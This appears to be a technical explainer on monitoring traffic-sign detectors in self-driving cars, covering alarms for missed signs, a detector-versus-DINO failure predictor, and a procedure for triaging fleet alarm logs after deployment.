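A classifier's monitor can't react to a sign that the detector has missed, and missed detections may be the more common failure. The detector in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, trained and tested on Belgian road scenes, missed 25% of signs in normal conditions, 50% in artificial rain and 60% in artificial fog.

The obvious remedy is to lower the score at which the detector reports a sign. In rain and fog, however, it would have had to report every candidate region it generated to get back to the 25% of normal conditions. The paper instead trains a second network to find the missed signs. It makes use of the fact that a missed sign usually still produces strong activations at its location inside the detector:

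1. The system takes one of the detector's internal feature maps and marks the regions with strong activations.
2. It ignores the regions where the detector has already reported a sign.
3. For each remaining region, it collects the highest value in each of 4,640 feature channels.
4. A small classifier decides from these values whether the region contains a missed sign or something else.

The table shows precision, the share of alarms that were for missed signs, when the system was set to find 80% of missed signs. The German images are full road scenes from GTSDB, not the cropped images from GTSRB mentioned in the paper's abstract.

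| Test images | Normal | Artificial rain | Artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 90.0% | 89.1% | 76.5% |
| German | 90.8% | 83.0% | 79.3% |

On the normal Belgian images, two simpler methods that rechecked the detector's rejected candidates reached only 28.9% and 49.0%. The good results on German scenes are encouraging because neither the detector nor the alarm was trained on them.

At these rates, out of 1,000 Belgian signs in normal conditions, the detector misses 250. The alarm catches 200 of those, misses the other 50 and raises 22 false alarms. In fog, the detector misses 600, and the alarm catches 480, misses 120 and raises about 147 false alarms. These are best-case figures because the paper measures recall only on signs the detector missed that still produced a marked region, which excludes signs that left no trace in the feature map. The alarm also learned from the detector's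 misses on its training images, which may differ from its misses on a new road.

A newer approach compares the detector with a network that was trained differently. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) pairs the object detector YOLOv8 with DINO, a general-purpose vision model trained on unlabelled images. The monitor converts each network's internal values into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. A small angle means the image is probably safe to use, and a large one means the detector has probably missed a person.

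The test used people in everyday photographs, not traffic signs. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with about 65% for three standard OOD methods. The monitor removes images in which the detector is likely to miss someone, but it doesn't find the missing people, and the detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the remaining images. On cartoons, with the same threshold, the detector found only 19.3% of the people in accepted images.

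An alarm that gives a location is more useful than a warning about the whole image, because the car can examine that region again in the next frame. A whole-image alarm is mainly a reason for the car to slow down. Neither method can detect a sign that has been stolen or is completely hidden behind a parked lorry, though a map could still show that a sign should be there.

Some errors arise after the classifier, such as the Tesla's switch from 30 to 50 in Brussels. Catching these errors requires a check on the final speed limit, and the safety case has to cover that check too.

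### Alarm logs after the car is on the road

The world changes after a team has finished its test set. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack and which a network would generally classify as pedestrians. New traffic signs cause the same problem, and a fleet's alarms can show where they have appeared. A workable procedure would be:

1. For each withheld label, save the crop, the full frame, the label, the anomaly score, the place and the time.
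2. Combine all images from the same place into one record per physical sign.
3. Count how many of the passing cars raised an alarm there.
4. Group signs that look alike and have a person examine each group.
5. Record whether the group shows a novel class, an unusual version of a known sign, a false alarm or something that isn't a sign.

The third step makes the number of alarms manageable. With a random false-alarm rate of 5%, about five of 100 passing cars would flag an ordinary sign, and rarely more than 12. If 60 of the 100 flag the same sign, something about the sign or its surroundings is causing the alarms. The sign may have a new design, or it may be a known sign that has faded and that the road authority should replace.

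If the sign is new, the team can add it to the map at once and add a class to the classifier later. Hodge and colleagues recommend returning to the specification at this point and updating the classifier, the monitor, the operational design domain definition and the safety case together. They also note that a monitor that keeps learning after launch changes its own specification. Automatic retraining on the alarm log is therefore risky. If the fleet withholds many labels in fog and the monitor learns to treat those images as normal, the alarms will stop, but the classifier may still make errors.

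Retraining also makes the old test results obsolete. The new classifier makes different mistakes and has different internal features, so the team has to choose the monitor's threshold again and repeat the test. Logged signs used for training can't be part of that test, and a design that now has its own class is no longer an unknown sign. The team therefore has to keep collecting new signs, and it should reserve some of each new kind for testing before it trains on the rest.

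The log contains only labels that the monitor withheld, so it has no record of novel signs that the monitor accepted. A log with few entries can therefore mean that the monitor is missing novel signs. Checking a random sample of accepted labels helps find common errors but is of little help with rare signs. If one sign in 10,000 is novel and the monitor accepts 37% of those, only about one in nine samples of 3,000 signs would contain an accepted novel sign. It is more productive to examine places where an accepted label contradicts the map, or where different cars have accepted different labels for the same sign.
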